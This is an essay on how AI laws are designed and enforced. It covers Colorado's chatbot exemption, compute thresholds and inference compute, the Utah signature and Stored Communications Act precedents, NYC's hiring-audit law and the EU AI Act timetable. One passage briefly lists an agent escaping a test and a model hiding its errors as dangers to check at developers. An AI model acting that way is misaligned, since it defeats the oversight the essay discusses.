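The chatbot's terms could put all 200 applications outside the law. The Colorado General Assembly exempted technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to provide information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exemption applies only if no person has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The chatbot's terms meet the second condition. The exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone obeys or enforces the policy.

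The first condition is less clear because legislators did not say whose intention counts. The recruiter is a person, and she intends to use the chatbot for hiring. If her intention counts, the exemption stops applying as soon as she pastes in the applications. It might also stop applying if she saved a standing instruction to rank applicants, since that could count as configuring the tool.

There is a good argument against that reading. The law applies only when a tool materially influences a consequential decision. If using a chatbot for such a decision always ended the exemption, the exemption would protect almost no chatbots that the law otherwise covered. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. In addition, the other verbs in the list, such as "advertised" and "marketed", mostly describe what sellers do.

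The exemption's opening words could also be used against the recruiter's company. They describe technology that provides consumers with information, which suggests that legislators had in mind something like the assistant on a bank's website, not a chatbot that a recruiter uses to rank strangers. But the law's definition of "consumer" includes employees, and most general chatbots do serve consumers. Under another provision, a deployer remains liable for its own conduct when it uses a tool in a way the developer did not intend. That shows that legislators expected unintended uses, but it doesn't settle whether the law covers a chatbot that meets the exemption's conditions. No court has yet had a chance to decide.

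If the broad reading is correct, the law will treat two employers very differently for doing the same thing. An employer that buys a recruiting product, which a start-up has built on the chatbot's model and advertised for hiring, owes applicants the law's notices, explanations and reviews. An employer that has the ordinary chatbot rank the same people, in breach of the chatbot's terms, owes them none of these. The second employer is using a tool outside its stated purpose, as a doctor may when prescribing a drug for an unapproved use, but with nothing like a doctor's training in the risks. General discrimination law would still protect the applicants, but they would probably not learn that a chatbot had rejected them.

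On either reading, the developer is legally safe because it didn't offer the chatbot for hiring. It also has no duty to act if it learns that customers use the chatbot for a forbidden purpose. The law doesn't count a component's maker as a developer if someone else built the component into a covered tool without the maker's actual knowledge. This law therefore gives developers a reason to forbid use in hiring but no reason to find out how often it happens, though a developer that wanted its product to be safe might check anyway.

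### Calling the decision something else

Rules on uses depend on how a use is categorized, and companies have some freedom to choose the category. Colorado's law excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. The August draft gave a closed bank account as an example of a decision that a bank must disclose to its customer, but the exclusion might apply if the bank closed the account because a model had flagged it as possibly fraudulent. The exclusion has a good purpose, because a detailed explanation could teach a fraudster how to avoid detection, but it also gives banks a reason to describe doubts about a customer's finances as doubts about the customer's honesty.

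Advertising is also excluded. An employer could use software to show a job advertisement mainly to men under 35, and hundreds of qualified people would never apply. Nobody would have rejected them, so the employer would have no decision to explain. Discrimination law may still forbid the practice, but the new law's notices and reviews would not help anyone discover it.

Some organisations do not need to change their descriptions. Insurers that already follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business, and most health-care organisations are exempt except when they make employment decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the organisations likely to use automated tools are exempt. It also notes that legislators removed the 2024 law's duty to take care against discrimination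 and its requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. Companies have less reason to avoid the new law only because it requires much less of them.

### Which loopholes neutral wording would close

If a rule about decisions did not mention technology, a company would gain nothing by saying that a human had decided. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already works this way for refused loans. The loophole therefore comes from regulating only the decisions that a machine has influenced, not from regulating decisions in general. The exemptions for spreadsheets, summarising tools and chat systems have the same cause. Colorado needed them because it was trying to separate automated decisions from ordinary office work.

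Neutral wording would leave other loopholes open. A bank could still call a refusal fraud prevention if the law excluded that activity, and an employer could still choose who sees its advertisements. These problems come from regulating a list of uses. Rules on models have similar loopholes, as in the AlienChat case, and so do rules on companies, as when a larger firm finances a start-up but doesn't control it. Neutral wording wouldn't help in either case, and lawmakers would need a second rule at another link. Numerical limits are a separate problem, because a company can stay just below them whether they measure computation, revenue or customers.

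Colorado couldn't simply remove references to technology from its law, though. A neutral rule can require a bank to give its reasons, but a rule that requires it to disclose its use of automated tools has to define those tools. Legislators could instead make fewer duties depend on that definition. If every rejected applicant had a right to an explanation and a second review, the recruiter's company would gain much less by denying that the chatbot mattered. It would also have to explain and review every rejection in which no machine played a part.

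## How each kind of rule goes out of date

A rule can also stop working because technology or people's habits change, even if nobody tries to avoid it. Supporters of technology-neutral rules expect this to happen mainly to rules that name a technology. The history of electronic signatures in the United States comes close to a controlled test of that belief, because Utah passed both a law that named a technology and a technology-neutral law for the same purpose.

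### Two signature laws in Utah

In the 1990s businesses wanted to make contracts by computer and needed to know that courts would enforce them. Utah responded on 9 March 1995 with its Digital Signature Act, which legislators built around one technology, public-key cryptography. The signer uses a key she keeps private to compute a signature from the document, and anyone can check the signature with a linked public key. Both keys are very long numbers. A business called a certification authority checks her identity and vouches that the public key is hers. The scheme, which the lawyer C. Bradford Biddle described in *Misplaced Priorities*, was ambitious and included rules for the certification authorities and for the online databases that supported them.

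The Act needed amending almost at once. In 1996, legislators replaced 18 of the 29 sections listed for repeal in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, the bill that eventually repealed the Act.

Two neutral laws followed, a 1999 model law for the states called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-Sign Act of 2000. According to FindLaw's *E-Signature Laws Click Into Action*, an electronic signature under these laws can be any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. Both a typed name and a signature made by Utah's method can qualify. FindLaw counted 47 states, including Utah, that had adopted a version of the model law. The Utah Code's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000) bars anyone from denying a signature legal effect "solely because it is in electronic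 form".

Utah therefore had both kinds of law for six years, until it repealed the specific one in 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, the state repealed the Act because it conflicted with the neutral laws and because public-key technology had not caught on there. The neutral laws are still in force.

Biddle (1997) argued in *Legislating Market Winners* that laws like Utah's imposed one view of how electronic commerce would develop, and that states should abandon them and only remove specific legal barriers. Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a state could avoid picking winners if it let people contract out of its rules. That would have protected businesses that preferred another method, but it wouldn't have persuaded anyone to use the state's chosen method.

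The comparison favours neutral wording, but by less than it seems to. Utah's legislators picked a sound technology, public-key cryptography, which now protects most web traffic. They misjudged whether ordinary people would go to a certification authority before signing a contract. The neutral laws lasted partly because they guaranteed less. A typed name can be valid, but it proves little about who typed it. The neutral wording also wasn't always clear. Freedman (2001), in *The Electronic Signatures Act*, complained that E-Sign contained confusing and contradictory provisions. Finally, a safety law that no longer covers dangerous products does more harm than a signature law that nobody uses, because it leaves people unprotected and they may not realise it.

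### Six months in 1986

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 went out of date in a different way, because people changed how they stored e-mail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, investigators need a warrant to make a provider hand over e-mail it has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, they can use a subpoena, or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant, if the customer is eventually told. In 1986 people usually downloaded their e-mail, so a message still on the provider's computer after six months looked abandoned. Storage then became cheap, and people began to leave years of letters, photographs and bills with their providers, so the rule for abandoned messages now applied to files they had chosen to keep.

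The rest of the Act was worded broadly enough that courts have applied it to text messages, private Facebook messages and YouTube videos, none of which existed in 1986. The 180-day limit doesn't name a technology either, but it went out of date because it was based on an assumption about how people used e-mail, and that assumption stopped being true.

In 2010, after the government had obtained 27,000 of a suspect's e-mails without a warrant, a federal appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed this. Congress still didn't change the text. McCutcheon (2024) counted a decade of failed attempts at reform, and Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, described the forty-year-old rules as "frozen in time". They propose requiring a warrant for all content, whatever its age, and this rule would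 be harder to outgrow because it has no age threshold.

### What the compute thresholds stood for

Thresholds for training compute are AI law's version of the 180-day limit. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26, a figure California later used in SB 53.

These figures are totals, not speeds. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total with a simple formula:

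training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

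When Toner and Fist summarised their workshops in 2023, they gave several reasons for using this measure. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute were more capable. Compute was also fairly easy to define and verify, and a high threshold would automatically exempt small developers, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo adds that the relationship between compute and ability was predictable. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors fell steadily as developers used more data and computation in pretraining. A regulator could therefore guess roughly how capable a model would be before it was finished.

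Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The EU's threshold was about half that, so it covered models roughly in the same class as GPT-4. The American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's total, so it covered only models well beyond any yet released. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the executive order.

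### Ability without the training compute

In 2023, Toner and Fist did not expect compute thresholds to work as a complete solution for long, because new methods might use computation differently. Such methods soon appeared. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which takes more computation each time someone uses it. Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system on one attempt in ten, and its user can easily check whether an attempt worked. In 30 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 96% of the time, because 0.9^30 is about 0.04. The extra attempts raise the chance of success without changing the model's training compute.

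The computation a model does when it is used doesn't count towards a threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's emerging standards, and found that none of them imposed any duty based on this computation. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that does more computation when it is used.

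OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a selective mathematics contest for American high-school students, and that the smaller o1-mini solved 70%. Epoch AI thinks that training o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations, the EU's legal threshold, and that training o1-mini and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took fewer. If so, the EU's presumption applies to o1 but not to o1-mini, which was nearly as good at mathematics.

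Epoch AI's methods are evidence that the link between training compute and test scores has weakened. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. It doesn't do this for reasoning models, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Other changes affect training itself:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The EU and California both count this computation. But an operation spent this way may add more of a particular skill than one spent on pretraining, so the same total can now produce a more capable model.
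- **Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The preamble to the EU's Act counts the computation used to generate such data. A start-up that trains on another company's outputs, however, doesn't have to count what that company spent to build the model that wrote them.
- **Distillation and other reuse.** *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that distillation separates what a small model can do from the original training run. Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper still. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), puts its cost at typically less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining.

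*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that any measure of a model's performance should include the computation the model uses when it runs. A law would have trouble including this, because a developer can't know before release how much computation its customers will use, and a total for all customers would mostly measure popularity. A million people asking for recipes could use more computation than one criminal searching for a flaw in a hospital's software. Limiting the computation a model may use for each task would make more sense, but the developer can enforce such a limit only on its own service.

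Ansari would rather supplement the thresholds with controls on use. Ansari assessed twenty such controls, and fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning could remove any controls built into the model.

### Too many models and too few

Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced up to mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It lists another 22 that it thinks fell below that threshold, though it can't rule out that they reached it. The table compares some of these with models below the threshold. The DeepSeek figure is calculated with the formula above, using the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens.

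| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (2023) | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| o1-mini (2024) | No figure | Probably below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| o4-mini (2025) | No figure | Probably below | Below |

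Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, is at the EU's threshold and o4-mini is not, even though o4-mini is much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model it released as a rival to o1, by further training DeepSeek-V3. R1 would have crossed the threshold only if that further training had used twice as much computation as the original DeepSeek-V3 run.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI knew of 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. In May 2025, it projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (with a range of 61 to 528). For its central projection, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a tenth of the size of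 the largest run about 18 months later.

In early 2025 Caputo expected nearly the opposite problem. Developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and researchers warned that good training text was running out. If more computation stopped producing better models, the best ones might no longer use noticeably more training compute than the rest. Developers still pursue pretraining, as Anthropic's recent delay shows, but they now rely on other methods too. A fixed threshold will go out of date in either case, covering too many models if training runs keep growing, as Epoch AI projects, or missing too many capable ones if they stop growing, as Caputo feared.

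Ansari still considers compute thresholds a good first screen for finding models that deserve a closer look. A model that took 10^26 operations to train is very unlikely to be trivial, and its developer knows roughly where it will fall relative to the threshold before training begins. But it is a mistake to treat a model below the threshold as safe. Company-level rules with fixed sums of money also need revision, because spending on AI is growing quickly and more firms will cross any given line.

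### Lists of uses, and duties that assume a method

Use-level rules avoid these problems with numbers, but they require lawmakers to predict which uses will matter. The European Commission proposed the EU's list of high-risk uses in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Legislators changed the list during negotiations, but the duties for those uses will not apply until December 2027, when parts of the list will be more than six years old.

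The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within areas already on it, such as education and employment. It must also review the list every year. In one such review, it singled out self-help and emotional-support chatbots for monitoring and called for more evidence, according to digitalGOV, the Portuguese government's digital portal. These chatbots don't clearly fit any of the listed areas, so the Commission might need legislators to add a new one. Colorado's list of consequential decisions has a similar gap, because it covers decisions such as hiring and lending, which don't include a chatbot's bad advice to a lonely teenager.

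Legislators reopened the EU Act in 2026 with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who think it demands too little could also object that changing a law's dates doesn't bring its rules up to date.

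A duty can go out of date even when its trigger is broad enough to cover new technology. New Mexico's House Bill 60, as Wang and colleagues describe it, defines AI to include tools that generate content. Yet it would require disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and the "factors in the data" behind an output. Although the bill names no technique, its drafters had traditional scoring models in mind. A bank using such a model could easily say that the data came from its own loan records and that the factors were income, debts and time in the current job. The bank in Denver would struggle to answer the same questions about the chatbot that rated its applicant a poor risk. The chatbot's developer trained it on trillions of words, and no column in a table corresponds to the reason for the rating. A list of every website in the training data would be enormous and would not help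 the woman understand her rating.

The EU Act's history also counts against the idea that neutral laws always last longer. Some in industry wanted to limit its definition of AI to machine learning, but legislators chose broader, more neutral wording, which makes it easier to cover later techniques. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. If legislators had kept strictly to that principle, a developer like OpenAI would have had no duties for its most capable models as such. Both the broad definition and the special rules made the Act cover more, but only the first was neutral. The special rules brought the Act up to date, but they also introduced the threshold of 10^25, which went out of date faster than any other part.

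### Whether lawmakers come back

Some scholars think it is useful for specific laws to go out of date. Paul Ohm, an American law professor, made this argument about surveillance. Under a technology-neutral surveillance law, police automatically gain power over each new means of communication without any debate about whether they should have it. A law about one technology eventually stops fitting, and officials then have to return to the legislature, where elected members must decide again.

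The history of American wiretap law partly supports Ohm. The federal wiretap law of 1968 covered only the interception of sounds, so it left digital messages largely unregulated. Senator Patrick Leahy called the law "hopelessly out of date", and Congress passed the 1986 Act. But the 1986 Act also went out of date, and Congress has not changed its 180-day rule for forty years.

The difference may lie in who wanted a new law. In 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service, senators worried that the gap threatened privacy, held back American technology, exposed police to lawsuits and put evidence at risk in court, so nearly everyone had something to gain from a new law. By 2015 some federal agencies preferred to keep the existing law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which can't obtain warrants, argued that a warrant requirement would obstruct its investigations. An outdated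 law forces lawmakers to act only if it hurts someone with enough influence to make them revise it.

Ohm's argument is hard to apply to AI safety. Officials ask for a new law when one that gives them a power stops working, but developers lose nothing by keeping quiet when a law that puts duties on them stops covering their most dangerous models. The people at risk may not know that anything has changed.

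China has revised its technology-specific rules much more often. Its internet regulator brought in rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. It issued the synthetic-media rules days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules already covered generated text, but officials still wrote new ones for services like ChatGPT within months. China's record shows that a government can keep specific rules current if an agency can and will rewrite them. It isn't evidence for the democratic part of Ohm's argument, since the agency did not have to persuade an elected legislature. A company that offers a chatbot in China may also have to comply with several overlapping sets of rules.

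Neutral laws have their own democratic weakness. When legislators write only that a high-risk system must be accurate and secure, somebody else has to decide how accurate and how secure. In the EU, private standards bodies do much of that work, and industry has a strong influence in them. The standards can change without a vote in parliament, which helps keep the law current, but elected members may never debate the most important choices.

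### Ways to keep a rule current

The quickest remedy is to let a regulator change the rule. Toner and Fist thought this essential for any definition of frontier AI. Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to provide for revision from the start, but add that changing a number isn't enough if it no longer measures the right thing. The EU lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add other criteria.

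A power to revise is useful only if officials use it. The Commission's research centre published six studies on general-purpose models in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports. Four months later, the Commission had put off new rules on the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, when Ansari surveyed it. California's legislature has kept more control. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only legislators can make them.

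Another remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress has used sunset clauses for one of the government's main foreign surveillance powers, which it renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The intelligence agencies wanted to keep the power, so the deadline put pressure on its supporters to defend it in public. With a safety rule for AI developers, the deadline would help the rule's opponents, who could get rid of it by doing nothing. A required review on a fixed date would be safer, because the old rule would stay in force while legislators argued.

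Lawmakers can also rely on broad wording. The EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" will not go out of date when developers change their methods, and the 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. But Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff. Caputo also notes that even the Act's broad terms assume that "models" are the right thing to regulate, though the danger may increasingly come from agents and other systems built around them.

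Lawmakers could instead set a threshold that moves by itself, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that threshold, whereas 235 models would by then have passed the fixed threshold of 10^26. A moving threshold would keep the number manageable, but older models would no longer be covered once newer ones used enough additional computation. Toner and Fist distinguish between regulating models because they are the newest and regulating them because they are dangerous. A moving threshold suits rules meant to give governments early warning of new abilities, but it is much less suitable for a rule against biological weapons, because a model that can help make one is no safer after a competitor releases a better model.

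Legislators could also decide in advance what happens if nobody revises the rule, and choose something developers would dislike. For example, the threshold could fall by half every two years unless the regulator published a reasoned decision to set a different one. Developers would then have a reason to supply evidence for a better measure instead of waiting for the old one to fail. But if the regulator missed its deadline, the law would apply to many smaller companies whose models might pose little danger.

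## How many must comply and who can check them

The more companies a law covers, the more its regulator must check. That number depends heavily on whether the rule attaches to models or to decisions, because a few developers train the models that a great many organisations use. Economists have studied the same problem for pollution.

### Counting the points

A carbon dioxide tax is far easier to collect on coal, oil and gas near their source than from everyone who drives a car or heats a house, because the fuel passes through relatively few mines, wells and refineries before it reaches millions of users. Metcalf and Weisbach calculated in *The Design of a Carbon Tax* that the United States could cover about 80% of its emissions by collecting the tax from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90% at a modest additional cost.

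The AI industry has a similar structure. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, while far more businesses use those firms' models. Suppose one developer rents its model to 200 software firms. Each firm builds a hiring product and sells it to 100 employers, each of which uses it to reject 500 applicants a year.

| What a regulator might check | How many there are |
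|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| Hiring products built on it | 200 |
| Employers using those products | 20,000 |
| Rejections | 10 million a year |

If the regulator has 50 inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and a proper check takes one inspector ten days, they can do 1,100 checks a year. At that rate, they would check each employer about once every 18 years. They could instead check all the hiring products in less than three months, or keep a permanent team at the developer.

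The work of complying multiplies in the same way. If each employer spent 20 hours a year on notices and records, together they would spend 400,000 hours, equivalent to more than 200 full-time jobs. Some of that time would be well spent, on explanations that rejected applicants could use and that the developer couldn't write.

Regulators also don't have to visit everyone. Tax offices audit a small share of returns and rely on penalties to keep other taxpayers careful. Some users of AI already have a supervisor. Examiners visit the Denver bank anyway, and they could add questions about chatbots to their usual list. A warehouse company hiring a manager has no such examiner, so the large number of users is a bigger obstacle to enforcing rules on hiring than to enforcing rules on lending.

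### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whether it comes from an ambulance or a speedboat, so a tax at the mine targets that damage. The harm a model does depends much more on how it is used. The developer in the example is easy to find, but an inspector there would learn little about whether a particular employer had treated its applicants fairly.

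A carbon tax on a coal mine also raises the price for everyone who later buys the coal, which gives them a reason to burn less even if the mine owner doesn't know who they are. A duty on an AI developer gives the model's users no similar reason to take care. For example, a law that makes a developer test whether its model helps with biological weapons doesn't give a loan officer who uses the model any more reason to read an applicant's file carefully.

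Emissions also have a common unit, so Metcalf and Weisbach could calculate what share of them a tax would cover. Nobody can calculate whether ten developers account for 80% of the harm from AI, because a stolen password, an unfair rejection and an epidemic can't be measured in the same unit.

Finally, unlike a tonne of coal, which burns only once, a model with published weights can be copied by anyone, so a regulator may not know whom to check.

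The comparison works best for dangers that arise at the developer or stay with the model wherever it is used, such as the theft of weights, an agent's escape from a test, or a tendency to hide errors. Checking the few developers is both convenient and appropriate for these dangers. It is also a convenient way to investigate an unfair rejection, but most of the evidence is elsewhere.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

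The best evidence on how a use-level AI rule works in practice comes from New York City. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for differences by race and gender, and must post the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

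The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the employer might be breaking other laws. The idea was that applicants would use the published results to choose where to apply, which would push employers towards fairer tools.

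In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit report up to early November 2024 and found 44. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten of the largest American companies.

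### What a missing audit means

These numbers look like widespread noncompliance but don't prove it, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. A tool meets that condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence.

Suppose a hotel and a department store lease the same tool. The hotel gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than either of the other two. The department store also gives the score 40%, but gives the interview 45% and the work sample 15%. It doesn't need an audit, as long as the score never overrules the other evidence. An applicant who visits both websites will find an audit only on the hotel's,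 and can't tell whether the store is breaking the law.

*Null Compliance*, named for this problem, lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping its audit private. It may have sent its notice by e-mail, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not. The 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

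The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, but this may be because the tools are fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them. Not publishing could be cheaper, since a published ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

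The city department responsible for the law did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

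The department relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software screened her has nothing to complain about. Even an applicant who did know might have gotten nowhere. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and most never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. These details come from Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits of hiring tools and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

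The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found very little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department took all 32 from academic and civil-liberties publications that listed employers with public audits, so it checked only companies that had already published one.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but the department was unlikely to find any, because it waits for complaints and checks only the companies that publish audits. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find unreported violations, citing limited resources. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller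 concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

Much of this failure comes from choices the city could have made differently. It could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement about its hiring tools, even if it uses none. Failing to file would then be a violation, and an employer that lied would have signed a false statement. The city could also publish all the audits in one place so applicants wouldn't have to search hundreds of websites. But the city would receive many statements from employers with nothing to report, and somebody would still have to check a sample of them.

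The number of audits is harder to reduce. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, but the law puts duties only on employers. If 100 employers lease one tool, each may need to post an audit, even though they and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data. A duty on the vendor would be simpler to check, but New York City has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national legislature would have more freedom to choose whether to put the duty on vendors or employers.

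### Colorado's enforcement budget

Colorado legislators postponed their 2024 law on high-risk AI until June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. A court order in xAI's lawsuit has also delayed enforcement of the replacement law.

The money set aside for the successor gives some idea of what to expect. In Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan analysts estimated that the state would need 0.4 of a post for one year, at a cost of about $56,000. That is two days a week of one lawyer's time, and all of it is for consulting the public and writing rules. For the following year they budgeted nothing. (They wrote on 6 May, when the bill was still before the Senate.)

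The attorney general's office would handle complaints about automated decisions alongside its other complaints about deceptive business practices, and would investigate as resources allowed. The analysts expected few court cases because they assumed developers and deployers would obey the law. New York City's experience suggests there may also be few cases because people don't find out about violations.

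A small office can still deter violations if the penalties are large. Colorado's bill sets a maximum of $20,000 for each violation. A company with a 1% chance of being caught for one violation faces an expected penalty of at most $200, but one that failed to send 1,000 notices might face a much larger penalty. However, the bill also requires the attorney general to warn a company before taking action and give it 60 days to fix the problem. If the company fixes it in time, it pays no civil penalty, however high the maximum is. This grace period lasts until 2030 and does not protect companies that the attorney general can show broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

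Colorado's bill improved on New York City's law in one way, by requiring companies to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. An investigator who asks about an old decision should therefore have records to examine. The attorney general must also report to legislators on enforcement actions every year from 2028, so legislators will at least know whether anyone is enforcing the rules.

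Colorado's analysts also ran into a problem that could affect any law on the use of AI. When they estimated the cost of the 2024 law, they assumed it would cover none of the state's own computer systems. Most of those systems used programmed legal rules to work out things like benefit payments. Software companies then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had to catalogue these products, assess their risks and take steps to comply.

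The number of organisations that a use-level law covers can therefore grow through routine software updates, without anyone at those organisations deciding to adopt AI. A state with its own technology office could track this, but a landlord with 12 apartments might not notice that his tenant-screening program had started to rank applicants. The 2026 law may also apply to some of the older state systems that the analysts had left out, because its definition covers any computation that uses personal data to help make a covered decision.

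### The EU's two timetables

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a few companies at the model layer and on many at the decision layer, and the two sets of duties have progressed at different speeds.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | Not yet |
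| Main enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities |

Legislators set the dates for high-risk uses in amendments they passed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, it tied the new dates to when technical standards and the system for checking products against them would be ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

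This fits the idea that a few similar companies are easier to regulate than many different ones. Model developers can follow a single code of practice, whereas a recruitment tool and a credit-scoring system need different tests. But the timing is weak evidence, because fears about Europe's competitiveness also slowed the Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Even when the duties for high-risk uses begin, enforcement will vary by country. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that effective enforcement will also depend on member states designating national authorities and giving them adequate resources.

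The AI Office started work on general-purpose models soon after its powers took effect. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks later, and asked extra questions about the Article 55 duties if their models carried systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that supervision had been very cooperative until then. (Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such developers.)

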